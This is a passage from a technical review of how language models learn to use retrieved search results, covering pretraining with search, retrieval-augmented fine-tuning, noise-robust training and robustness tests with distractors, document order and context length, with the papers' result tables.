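QueryLM still uses computing time to process search results. Each baseline has the same architecture and roughly the same computing budget, but uses all of it on documents. At 3.3 billion parameters, both models processed 99.8 billion tokens, but only 64.0 billion of QueryLM's were document text. In a smaller experiment on Wikipedia, with 360 million parameters, the baseline processed twice as much document text as QueryLM. The comparison is fair because a developer with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off, but the measured gap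 is the benefit of practising search minus the harm from reading fewer documents.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the models on eight question sets, four of which require combining facts. For the main results, the models searched the open web through Tavily, a commercial search engine. Each cell gives the baseline's average score in percent, then QueryLM's.

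| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After standard fine-tuning | After search-heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5 / 24.8 | 16.5 / 22.2 | 22.4 / 26.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6 / 30.3 | 20.4 / 27.8 | 33.1 / 36.0 |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9 / 32.0 | 27.5 / 33.7 | 36.9 / 39.4 |

The first column counts answers that contain the reference answer, while the other two use a language model as judge, so scores can be compared within a column but not across the row.

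Before fine-tuning, the baselines received QueryLM's own queries and results, so the scores at that stage measure only how well each model used them. Whether retrieval helped a baseline depended on the search engine. The 1.4-billion-parameter baseline scored 15.2% without search, 11.9% with a local Wikipedia index, 13.8% with the local web index and 18.6% with Tavily. QueryLM gained from all three, going from 13.5% to 20.4%, 23.8% and 30.3%. It had trained with the local web index and never with Tavily, which searches the open web, but it scored 6.5 points higher with Tavily.

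The standard fine-tuning used a common mixture of conversations with some searches added. The search-heavy version used about 53,000 conversations, 21% of them selected for inserted searches. After fine-tuning, each model wrote its own queries. The baselines closed much of the gap but were still 2.5 to 3.8 points behind after the search-heavy version. The 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia remained much further behind, at 7.3% against 19.4%.

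Later training may still be able to replace search in pretraining. The search-heavy stage contained about 35 million tokens, or one for every 2,800 in the largest model's pretraining, and a longer stage might have closed the gap. It also used the same search markers as QueryLM's pretraining, so the baselines had to learn a format that QueryLM had already been trained on. The published confidence intervals cover the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs. In further tests, the 3.3-billion-parameter models scored nearly the same. With one search per question and answers graded by string match, QueryLM scored 36.9% and the baseline 36.8%. On FreshQA, a set of 500 questions that includes changing facts, they scored 25.4% and 24.2%, each with a margin of error of nearly four points.

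To separate reading from searching, Ponkshe and colleagues had a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, write the queries for both QueryLM and the baseline after the search-heavy fine-tuning. QueryLM stayed ahead at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the baseline overtook it at 3.3 billion. They suggest that larger models make up for the missing practice with more stored knowledge and better reasoning over their context. If so, the largest QueryLM's remaining advantage comes from how it searches. Results on the questions that combine facts are consistent with this. Allowing a second search raised the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM's score by 1.5 points and the baseline's by 0.2.

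### Uninformative results and unfamiliar ones

In a further experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues varied the quality of the search results during training. They measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The models had 360 million parameters, and the test text came from 400 Wikipedia articles outside the training data.

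One model trained on ordinary search results, another on ideal results, and a third on summaries of the ordinary results. The ideal results were summaries of the document the model was learning to predict, so they contained the fact each query was meant to find. In the table, "prepared" results are the kind each model trained on. The baseline trained without search results, so its prepared results are the ordinary kind. "Live" results are those returned for queries written at test time.

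| Results seen in training | No results | Prepared results | Live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 7.57 | 10.01 | 9.70 |
| Ordinary | 7.96 | 7.44 | 7.78 |
| Summarised | 7.60 | 7.09 | 7.47 |
| Ideal | 10.17 | 5.03 | 10.07 |

The model trained on ideal results scores 5.03 when given ideal results, by far the best figure in the table. With live results its score rises to 10.07, barely better than the 10.17 it gets with no results. This is partly because live results are less informative. They come from other documents that often lack the needed fact, so any model would predict worse with them. Live results are also unfamiliar to this model, which was always given the answer in training.

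The division of a raw drop into mismatch cost and difference in difficulty can separate the two. It calls for a model trained on live results, and the nearest available is the one trained on ordinary results, which scores 7.78. Since lower perplexity is better, the signs are reversed:

$$\underbrace{10.07 - 5.03}_{\text{raw drop: } 5.04} = \underbrace{10.07 - 7.78}_{\text{mismatch cost: } 2.29} + \underbrace{7.78 - 5.03}_{\text{less informative: } 2.75}$$

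Mismatch therefore accounts for a little under half of the deterioration, or 37% on the logarithmic scale of the training loss. The split is approximate because even the ordinary training results had been filtered for overlap with the document, which is impossible for live results.

Misreading unfamiliar results explains little of the 2.29 gap, because the model trained on ideal results is already 2.21 worse than the one trained on ordinary results when neither is given any. It had apparently not stored in its weights the facts that the summaries always supplied. *More Room for Language* (Samuel, Charpentier and Wold, 2024) reports the same effect in models of up to 98 million parameters, which learned to fill in missing words while reading a paraphrase of the full text. Without retrieval, the largest model scored 41.5 on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 53.6 for a conventionally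 trained one. A version that received random text instead of the paraphrase half the time during training stored more facts itself and scored 49.1.

The model trained on ordinary results scores 7.44 with prepared results, 7.78 with live results and 7.96 with none. Live results therefore provide about a third of the benefit of prepared ones. Most of this loss is probably because live results contain less useful information, since the overlap filter had removed the least useful training results. Confirming this would require training another model on unfiltered results.

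Unfamiliarity with search results is clearly the main reason they hurt the baseline. Live results raise its perplexity from 7.57 to 9.70. Uninformative results alone can't explain this rise, since the baseline could have stayed at 7.57 by ignoring them. Prepared results raise perplexity even more, although they were chosen for their overlap with the text. Some of the damage may come from the format rather than the content, because each search interrupts the article with web text, preceded by markers that were absent from the baseline's training data.

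The baseline without search also predicts Wikipedia text better than the ordinary QueryLM does with live search (7.57 against 7.78), after training on twice as much of it. QueryLM did better at question answering, scoring 12.2% on single-fact questions against the baseline's 3.2%, but the baseline had no search in that test. The unfine-tuned baselines had no search on FreshQA either. A 400-million-parameter QueryLM with search also beat SmolLM3-3B, a much larger public model, by 24.8% to 23.6%, but SmolLM3-3B had no search. In all three comparisons, QueryLM's score therefore includes the benefit of search itself.

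Models trained to use search performed worse than comparison models when search was unavailable. After the search-heavy fine-tuning, the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM answered only 5.0% of questions correctly without search, compared with 15.4% for the baseline. When Feldman and colleagues blocked their 360-million-parameter model's lookups, its score for completing factual statements fell from 47.4% to 27.4%, compared with 46.3% for a conventional model.

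### Following false evidence

Ponkshe and colleagues also tested whether the models follow evidence that contradicts what they learned. They took 1,000 facts from the training documents and had another model rewrite the search results to support a plausible false value, such as 1889 for Einstein's birth year instead of 1879. They then measured the margin

$$\log P(\text{true value}) - \log P(\text{false value}),$$

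which is negative when the model prefers the false value.

After search-heavy fine-tuning, QueryLM followed the false evidence more closely than the baseline did at every size. At 1.4 billion parameters, QueryLM's margin fell from 0.21 without evidence to −1.47 with it, which makes the false value more than four times as likely as the true one. The baseline's margin fell from 0.25 to −0.82, which makes the false value a little over twice as likely. At 3.3 billion parameters, the margin with false evidence was −0.93 for QueryLM and −0.57 for the baseline.

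This pattern did not appear before fine-tuning. With false evidence, the 3.3-billion-parameter baseline reached a margin of −1.00 and QueryLM only −0.75. With true evidence, QueryLM had the larger margin, 0.89 against 0.48, but it had trained on these documents together with their search results. The baseline also reached 0.89 when the evidence was at the start of the input instead of directly before the fact. A conventionally trained model rarely sees a sentence interrupted by a block of background text, so much of the baseline's apparent failure to use true evidence came from where the evidence was placed.

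Ponkshe and colleagues count QueryLM's responsiveness as a strength, and it does help when the stored fact is out of date. But the overlap filter kept only results that resembled the document's later text, so it may also have taught the model to trust results too much for a live web, where some pages are false.

### From small models to frontier ones

These experiments can hold almost everything constant except the search text, which outsiders cannot do with a frontier model. They establish that unfamiliar search text can itself do harm, even when the model would have done better to ignore it. They do not establish how large the penalty is in a frontier model. QueryLM's lead before fine-tuning shrinks from 17.3 points at 400 million parameters to 8.1 at 3.3 billion. After search-heavy fine-tuning, it shrinks from 3.8 to 2.5, but after standard fine-tuning it shows no clear trend across the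 three sizes (5.7, 7.4 and 6.2 points). Three sizes are too few to project any of these figures to much larger models.

There is some independent evidence that conventional pretraining improves the use of retrieved text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters without retrieval, then gave them retrieved passages. On most of the multiple-choice tests, larger and longer-trained models gained more accuracy. Smaller models gained more in the probability they assigned to the correct answer, but often not by enough to make it their top choice. Perplexity results from small models, including those in the table above, may therefore be a poor predictor of how many more questions a large model would answer correctly with retrieval.

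The baselines also use a training method that some developers no longer use. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent built on a 30-billion-parameter model that was pretrained further on long records of agents at work, before any fine-tuning. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 among general models whose developers had begun to emphasise agentic abilities, and notes that systematic study of such further pretraining was still limited. The QueryLM experiments also do not include reinforcement learning, the stage at which most search agents learn to search, and they allow at most two searches per question.

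## Experiments that fine-tune on retrieved text and test in new domains

Most developers cannot afford to repeat pretraining, so they usually teach a pretrained model to use retrieved text by fine-tuning it. Each training example contains a question, a set of retrieved passages and a target answer. The model reads the passages but learns to produce only the answer, just as QueryLM read search results during pretraining without learning to produce them.

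Fine-tuning on retrieved text reinforces any habit that makes the target answers more likely. Developers want the model to find the relevant sentence and answer from it. But if the right passage always comes first in training, the model may learn to copy from the first passage, and if every answer is two words long, it may learn to stop after two words. It may also memorise facts that recur across the training questions. These habits all raise the score on new questions about the same collection, so a high score there doesn't show that the model has learned to find answers in the retrieved text.

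### RAFT and the single collection

Much of the later work uses retrieval-augmented fine-tuning. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) used it to train Llama-2-7B to answer questions about a document collection known in advance. Some training examples paired a document containing the answer with four distractors, and the others contained only distractors. The model did best when 40%, 60% or 100% of the examples included the document with the answer, depending on the question set. GPT-4 wrote the target answers, which quoted the relevant passage and reasoned from it.

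The comparison model was trained on the same questions without any documents. The test sets covered medical research (PubMed), questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), and three collections of programming documentation.

| Training and test | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without documents | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
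| Trained without, tested with | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained and tested with, plain answers | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| Trained and tested with, reasoned answers | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Giving documents to the model trained without them lowered four of its five scores. The difference between the second and third rows approximates the points lost to the mismatch when a model trains without documents. This difference is 21 points on HotpotQA, 16 on Hugging Face, 4 on Torch Hub and 23 on TensorFlow Hub, but −3 on PubMed. Adding reasoning to the answers then raised four of the five scores further, by up to 15 points.

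Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of documents. When they tested with the top three retrieved documents, the best training mix had three distractors for Natural Questions and one for HotpotQA. Training on only the document containing the answer gave worse results. Training with distractors also made models more robust to changes in the number of documents at test time.

All these tests used the collection the model had trained on, which is the setting the method is designed for. Some of the benefit probably would not carry over to another collection. Zhang and colleagues note that leaving out the document that contains the answer pushes the model to memorise answers, which helps only if live questions draw on the same facts. On the programming collections, the model trained and tested without documents did about as well as the one that used documents with plain answers, so memorisation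 was enough for many of those questions.

### Gains and losses across 13 domains

In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training carries over to other collections. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 450,000 general questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia or a collection of web text. Most of the reference answers were very short. They then tested the models in 13 domains, including finance, cooking, film plots, university syllabuses and IBM technical support, with documents suited to each. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

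All scores in the table are for Llama-3-8B with retrieval. The last column comes from a second training run, which used target answers generated by a teacher model, Mistral-7B.

| Questions | Before fine-tuning | After training on short answers | After training on teacher-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Web search | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Biomedical | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
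| Answerable only from the documents | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Long-form | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Average over all question sets | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on short answers had similar effects on the other two models. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.72 to 0.85 on web search but fell from 0.65 to 0.53 on long-form questions, and its average dropped from 0.64 to 0.59. The 1-billion-parameter model gained 0.12 on general questions but lost 0.10 on long-form ones, which left its average almost unchanged.

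Misrahi and colleagues considered three explanations for the losses. Relevant information might be distributed differently in the new documents, the questions might be phrased differently, or the models might have overfitted to the style of the training answers. The results for individual question sets suggest the third explanation. Llama-3-8B improved on all six sets with short answers, even though four of those sets used biomedical abstracts, film plots, syllabuses or search-engine snippets. It got worse on all eight sets where some or all of the reference answers were long. Without the six long-form sets, its average would have risen from 0.61 to 0.64.

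Training on the teacher-written answers provides a more direct test because the questions and passages stayed the same. It raised the long-form score from 0.49 to 0.67 and the technical-support score from 0.46 to 0.65, so unfamiliar documents can't be the main cause of the loss. After training on short answers, the model's long-form responses contained on average only 7% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 34% after training on the teacher's answers.

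A third training run also fits this explanation. Misrahi and colleagues trained on the short answers again but updated only the query and key matrices, the weights that determine which parts of the input the model attends to. The long-form score fell only to 0.58, and the average rose slightly to 0.62. With teacher-written answers, the choice of which weights to train made almost no difference.

The teacher's answers explain how the passages support the conclusion, which may also have improved the model's reading. When Llama-3-8B received documents chosen because they contain the answer, training on teacher-written answers raised its score from 0.83 to 0.86 on Natural Questions and from 0.78 to 0.81 on the biomedical set BioASQ. Training on short answers lowered both scores slightly.

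The results with those ideal documents also show that shift explains only part of the errors. Misrahi and colleagues estimate that, before fine-tuning, the three models fell 20 to 30% short of a perfect score even with ideal documents. On BioASQ, Llama-3-8B scored 0.775 with ordinary retrieval and 0.780 with ideal documents, so better retrieval would hardly have helped. The best fine-tuning recovered only about 3 of the 17 to 22 points this model was missing. The remaining gap may come from hard questions and grading errors as well as poor reading.

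Two more recent experiments are consistent with the view that a new topic does less harm than a new kind of output. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a small model fine-tuned in four domains to ask users clarifying questions kept its lead over prompted models in banking and telecommunications, where the subject was new but the form of the response was the same. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents fine-tuned on easy tasks collapsed on harder, unseen ones, and in most cases did worse than untrained agents that retrieved records of past attempts.

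Fine-tuning can damage the retriever in a similar way. *RAGAL* (2026) tuned the retriever of a government agency's technical-support assistant on support tickets. The share of relevant tickets among the retriever's top ten results rose from 66% to 85%, but the equivalent figure for documents fell from 88% to 85%. The loss became apparent only after a separate test for documents was built, and adding questions generated from the documents to the training data repaired it.

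### When the context matches but the answers do not

Developers can avoid one source of shift by training on passages from the same retriever that the live system uses. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) trained Gemma 4 31B, an open model, this way in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, and it performed worse than without this training.

The experiment used an engineering exam that US reactor operators had to pass until the regulator discontinued it. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote reasoned answers to 3,577 training questions. One version of Gemma trained on only the questions and answers. Another also received up to four handbook passages per question, which BM25 selected the same way as in the test. The scores on 697 questions from past exams were as follows.

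| Model | No retrieval | Fixed-size chunks | Chunks following handbook sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 51.9% | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained without passages | 75.6% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Trained with matching passages | not tested | 77.5% | 75.5% |

The model that had never trained with passages still did better with them, and it beat the model trained for exactly those conditions by a little over 2 points. The measured effect of the mismatch was therefore an improvement, though the gap is only 15 or 16 questions. The gap had the same direction for both reactor types and both kinds of chunk, but these comparisons share models and questions, so they are not independent.

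Hwang and colleagues suspect that the target answers were the cause. Gemini wrote them from passages that a different retriever selected, so Gemma may often have had to learn to assert facts that were missing from its own context. Misrahi and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving teacher and student the same passages. Hwang and colleagues didn't measure how much the two sets of passages overlapped. They also suggest that the handbooks may have contained too little irrelevant text for training with noise to help, or that the set of trainable weights may have been too small to learn both skills.

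Fine-tuning also changed which chunk format worked best. The untuned model scored higher with chunks that followed the handbooks' sections, but the fine-tuned models scored higher with fixed-size chunks. A developer who chose the format by testing the untuned model would have chosen the worse one for the fine-tuned models.

### The case for training on noise

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) introduces RetRobust, which trains a model on a mixture of top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. Llama-2-13B trained this way scored 2.7 points higher than the same model fine-tuned without retrieval when given the top search result, and 2.4 points higher when given low-ranked or random passages.

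To isolate the effect of noise, the experiment included a version trained only on top results. RetRobust beat this version by 0.2 points when given top results, 0.4 with low-ranked results, and 3.2 with random passages. Training with noise therefore helped mainly when the context at test time was very poor.

The trained 13-billion-parameter model also beat a prompted Llama-2-70B on Natural Questions with retrieval, 45.7 to 42.4, although the larger model led 38.4 to 34.1 without it. Size alone evidently did not make up for the missing training, but the smaller model's advantage may come partly from familiarity with the expected answer format, since only that model had been fine-tuned.

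Later methods choose the noise more deliberately. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the three kinds used in a method called RAAT: passages on the right subject without the answer, unrelated passages, and passages on the right subject with false information. Unrelated passages misled models least. RAAT computes the training loss for a good context and three noisy ones, then minimises

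$$L_{\max} + w\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2,$$

where $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest losses and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model thus trains on its worst case and pays extra for uneven performance. *OpenDecoder* (2026) uses a simpler recipe that replaces the lower half of the retrieved list with partly relevant and irrelevant documents and can also shuffle the order.

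Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that training on both answer-bearing and distracting passages made models more robust without reducing their ability to extract correct answers. The largest reported effect comes from *RAGShaper* (2026), which trains search agents. The agents' average exact match (EM) score fell from 48.8 to 33.8 when the training data contained no distractors. That experiment also removed the noise injected while the example searches were recorded, so the 15-point drop reflects both changes.

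Robustness to noise does not necessarily improve results in new domains. Misrahi and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked training passages with random distractors for their smallest model, and its average score went from 0.50 to 0.49. They then replaced four of the five test passages with random text. On general questions, the model trained with distractors kept 94% of its normal score, the ordinary fine-tuned model 83% and the untuned model 96%, so distractor training mostly repaired a weakness that fine-tuning had introduced. In other domains, the model trained with distractors kept 98%, the ordinary fine-tuned model 91% and the untuned model 88%, but both fine-tuned models had lower normal scores there.

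An older experiment, *RETRO-LI* (Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues, 2024), did find slightly better transfer. Adding random noise to the vectors of retrieved passages while training a model based on GPT-2 reduced perplexity in seven new domains by about 1% at most.

### Whether stronger models still need it

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared up to eight training recipes on older and newer models. Some recipes used only passages containing the answer, the top result or a random choice from the retrieved results. One used passages retrieved for a different question. The others were RetRobust, RAAT and a method that penalises variation between contexts. At test time, every model received the top five Wikipedia passages. The table gives average exact match (EM) over four question sets.

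| Model | Untuned | Trained on another question's passages | Worst recipe | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2 | 39.8 | 35.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8 | 45.9 | 41.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 41.3 |

The choice of recipe mattered less for the newer model in each family. For Llama-3-8B, training on the top result gave the best average, ahead of RetRobust at 47.8 and RAAT at 44.3. Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models do not need elaborate recipes, and suggest that newer models are better at detecting their own errors. On HotpotQA, the untuned Llama-3-8B was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, while Llama-2-7B was more confident in its wrong ones.

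Their most prominent figure overstates the trend. On TriviaQA, the relative gap between the best and worst of four ways to select passages shrinks from 14.65% (7.4 points) for Llama-2-7B to 4.36% (2.5 points) for Llama-3-8B. Across all eight recipes, the gap shrinks only from 7.4 to 6.4 points, partly because RAAT, one of the elaborate methods, did worst on Llama-3-8B.

On average, every recipe beat no training, so the results do not show that newer models can do without fine-tuning. But for every model in the table, training on passages retrieved for another question produced at least three-quarters of the largest gain, even though such passages can hardly teach a model to find evidence. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to give short answers in the expected form, which raises EM scores a lot. Llama-2-7B's untuned score of 2.2 is hard to explain otherwise.

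Ding and colleagues' findings are compatible with those on RetRobust, because RetRobust's mixture helped mainly with random passages and Ding and colleagues tested only with ordinary retrieval. Training on whatever the retriever returns is probably enough for a capable model with a decent retriever. A search agent that meets deliberately misleading pages may need more, as *RAGShaper*'s results indicate. It is still unclear whether models of 70 billion parameters or more need any such training. Ding and colleagues found that four ways to select passages gave scores within 2.4 points of each other for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but they report no untuned scores for comparison.

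### Two measurements of the mismatch cost

Ding and colleagues also trained models on HotpotQA and tested them on the other three question sets. Comparing these results with their main results shows how much the mismatch between training and test data lowers scores. The figures are exact-match (EM) scores for Llama-3-8B trained on randomly chosen retrieved passages.

| Test questions | Untuned | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on the tested set | Mismatch cost |
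|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.0 | 34.1 | 43.4 | 9.2 |
| WebQuestions | 27.0 | 28.7 | 53.2 | 24.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.8 | 61.9 | 60.6 | −1.3 |

Ding and colleagues describe this transfer as strong because HotpotQA training improved all three scores over the untuned model and the choice of passages made little difference. But training on the tested dataset would have raised two of those scores far more. Unfamiliar documents cannot explain this gap, because every run used the same Wikipedia collection and retriever. Answer conventions are a likelier cause. On WebQuestions, the gap falls from 24.5 to 14.6 points under F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The WebQuestions test has only 278 questions, so its figures are the least precise of the three.

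*ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model frozen and trains a small filter that weights each token of the retrieved text and adds the result to the model's internal state. The paper compares filters trained separately on each of four question sets with one trained on 150,000 general examples, using four language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

| Language model | Plain RAG | Filter trained on the tested set | Filter trained on general data | Mismatch cost |
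|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 | 2.9 |

The mismatch lowered average F1 by 2.2 to 3.8 points, which erased the filter's advantage over plain RAG on two of the four models. Two rival methods that convert documents into temporary weights lost a similar amount, between 2.0 and 4.4 points. Retrieval again used Wikipedia throughout, so the shift was in the questions and answers.

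Chen and colleagues also tested the general filter on five sets of medical questions, where it beat plain RAG by 1.0 to 2.8 points on average. They did not train a filter on medical data for comparison, so the effect of the mismatch on the score is unknown.

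## Experiments that degrade the retrieved text while the model stays fixed

In these experiments, researchers keep the model and the question the same, change one property of the retrieved context, and measure how much the score changes. They might ask a question alongside the one passage that answers it, then ask again with four irrelevant passages added. This identifies which property of the context lowers the score. The experiments are cheaper than fine-tuning and only require sending text to the model, not access to its weights, so they also work on commercial models.

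It does not identify why. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the fixed model's scores with the original context A and the altered context B. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the scores the same model would reach after training on contexts of each kind. Then

$$\underbrace{s_A - s_B}_{\text{observed loss}} = \underbrace{t_A - t_B}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(t_B - s_B) - (t_A - s_A)}_{\text{increase in mismatch cost}}$$

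These experiments measure only how performance changes when the retrieved text is degraded. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders rarely know whether the original text resembles it more than the degraded text does. A drop in performance shows that the model is sensitive to the change, but it does not prove that similarly degraded text was missing from training, because the degradation may simply make the task harder.

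Whether extra difficulty is a plausible rival explanation depends on the alteration. If researchers delete the sentence with the answer, no amount of training on altered text will restore it. If they only shuffle the passages, all the information remains, so extra difficulty is a less obvious explanation. It is still possible, because a transformer trained on every order might use passages in some positions less well than in others.

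### Irrelevant passages and distractors

Random text sometimes does little harm by itself. In another part of the chunking study, Muthyam replaced each retrieved chunk with a random one, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. As the probability rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with the answer in the context fell from 67.2% to 54.1%, and exact match (EM) fell from 42.1% to 33.9%. Dividing EM by the share with the answer present gives 0.63 in both cases, so the loss seems to come almost entirely from the evidence that the random chunks displaced. Random passages also did little harm to the untuned model of Misrahi and colleagues on general questions.

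Distractors are more dangerous than unrelated passages because they concern the right subject, but ordinary retrieval does not always find the worst ones. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes two other sources, a retriever tuned to return passages related to the question but not to its answer, and a strong language model that writes several kinds of misleading passages. For a sizeable minority of questions, pooling the methods produced passages that were much more distracting than those from any single method. A test that uses only ordinary search results can therefore understate how badly a passage could mislead a model, although live search may seldom return passages that bad.

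Most of these tests use short passages of plain text. *MUDDLE* (2026) extends them to whole documents that combine text with other media, and separates distractors on the same topic from random documents. It also cites earlier evidence that some off-topic documents can improve answers, so the amount of irrelevant text is a poor measure of its harm.

A distractor also makes the task harder for a human reader, who has to rule out a plausible wrong answer. A drop in performance when distractors are added is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the text is unfamiliar to the model.

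In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models with the purest kind of distractor, the correct passage with the answer deleted. Their benchmark has 48,322 questions generated from more than 400 reports on finance, economics and policy, and they ran nine models on 6,000 of the questions. They also translated passages into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the answer. In other tests, they kept the correct passage but altered the question with typos, synonyms, new grammar or irrelevant additions. A final test used the top three results from each of three real retrievers. The table gives the share of responses they counted as robust for five of the models.

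| Model | Altered questions | Altered passages | Real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that altered documents are the weak point of every model, regardless of size. But their scoring rule can conflict with their prompt. The prompt told every model to answer strictly from the passages and to reply "no such info" if the passages were unrelated to the question. When the answer is missing from the passage, a model that knew the answer without retrieval gets credit only for giving it, and a model that did not know gets credit only for replying that the information is missing. A model that knows the answer can therefore get no credit for following the prompt.

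The scores are also absolute levels, so they don't measure the change from an unaltered test. GPT-4.1 scored 0.645 on the reworded questions, but the rewording did not cause the whole 35-point shortfall, because some answers would have been wrong anyway. The low scores for altered passages indicate a practical weakness in recognising when evidence is missing, but little can be inferred from them about how well the models read unfamiliar evidence.

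### Number and order of documents

The findings are more favourable when the retrieved text comes from realistic searches. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), from Bloomberg and the University of Michigan, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3. Two retrievers, one using keywords and one using learned similarity, supplied between 5 and 100 Wikipedia paragraphs per question. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

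The first measure, the no-degradation rate, is the share of cases in which a model answers at least as well with retrieval as without it. Every model scored above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

These figures overstate robustness, because a question the model gets wrong both with and without retrieval counts as no degradation. A model that got every question wrong would score 100%. Retrieval turned a correct answer from Mistral-Large into a wrong one in about 14% of cases. For a model that answers half the questions correctly without retrieval, that would be 28% of its correct answers. Having more correct answers to lose also helps explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama was less robust than the 8-billion one.

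Mistral-Large beat o3-mini without retrieval. With retrieval, it fell behind o3-mini and below its own unaided score. Greater difficulty does not explain this drop well, because the model could have ignored the documents and kept its unaided answer. But some of the 14% may be grading noise, because the judge agreed with GPT-4o, the alternative judge Cao and colleagues had considered, on only 93% of a sample of 2,000 answers.

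For most models, accuracy generally rose with the number of documents. Cao and colleagues advise adding documents up to the input limit if the budget allows. However, many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show, because larger sets of documents corrected some answers and made others wrong.

This seems to contradict Muthyam, whose system did best with three chunks and worse with four or five. But the details suggest a fault in the set-up. With 120-token chunks, going from three to five raised the share of questions with the answer in the context from 76.6% to 81.8%, yet EM fell from 49.6% to 19.6%. With 140-token chunks, EM was 26.0% with four chunks but 45.4% with five. Gradual distraction would not produce such jumps. The prompt put the question after the chunks, so the question may have been cut off when the input exceeded the small model's 512-token limit. The Bloomberg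 and Michigan results are a better guide to models with long context windows.

The third question was whether document order matters. Cao and colleagues gave each model the same documents in ranked, reversed and random order, and scored the consistency of its answers as $1 - 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of correctness (0 or 1) across the three orders. A question scores 1 if the model answers it correctly in all three orders or in none, and about 0.06 otherwise. All models averaged above 0.8, which means that reordering changed whether the answer was right for fewer than about 21% of questions.

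Average accuracy barely depended on document order. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the documents in ranked order, while the other nine models did better with the reverse, which puts the best-ranked document next to the question. Missing information cannot explain the difference, since the evidence is identical. The difference could come from the layouts each model was trained on or from how its architecture handles position, but this test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

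Cao and colleagues also estimate how much perfect consistency would help by taking the best answer to each question across the three orders. The gain is large, but part of it would appear even if order had no systematic effect, because picking the best of several answers raises the score when the answers vary at random.

Cao and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training. In one, the model first answered without retrieval and then saw that draft alongside the documents. This made all the models more robust but could lower their best score. In the other, the model first picked out the relevant documents and then answered from those alone. This had helped in earlier work with artificial noise, but it did not improve robustness here. They suspect that irrelevant passages in real search results are harder to recognise than artificial noise.

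### Length when the answer is present

Adding documents makes the context more likely to contain the answer, but also makes it longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) isolates the effect of length. In tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. The inputs stayed well within the lengths that the models supposedly supported.

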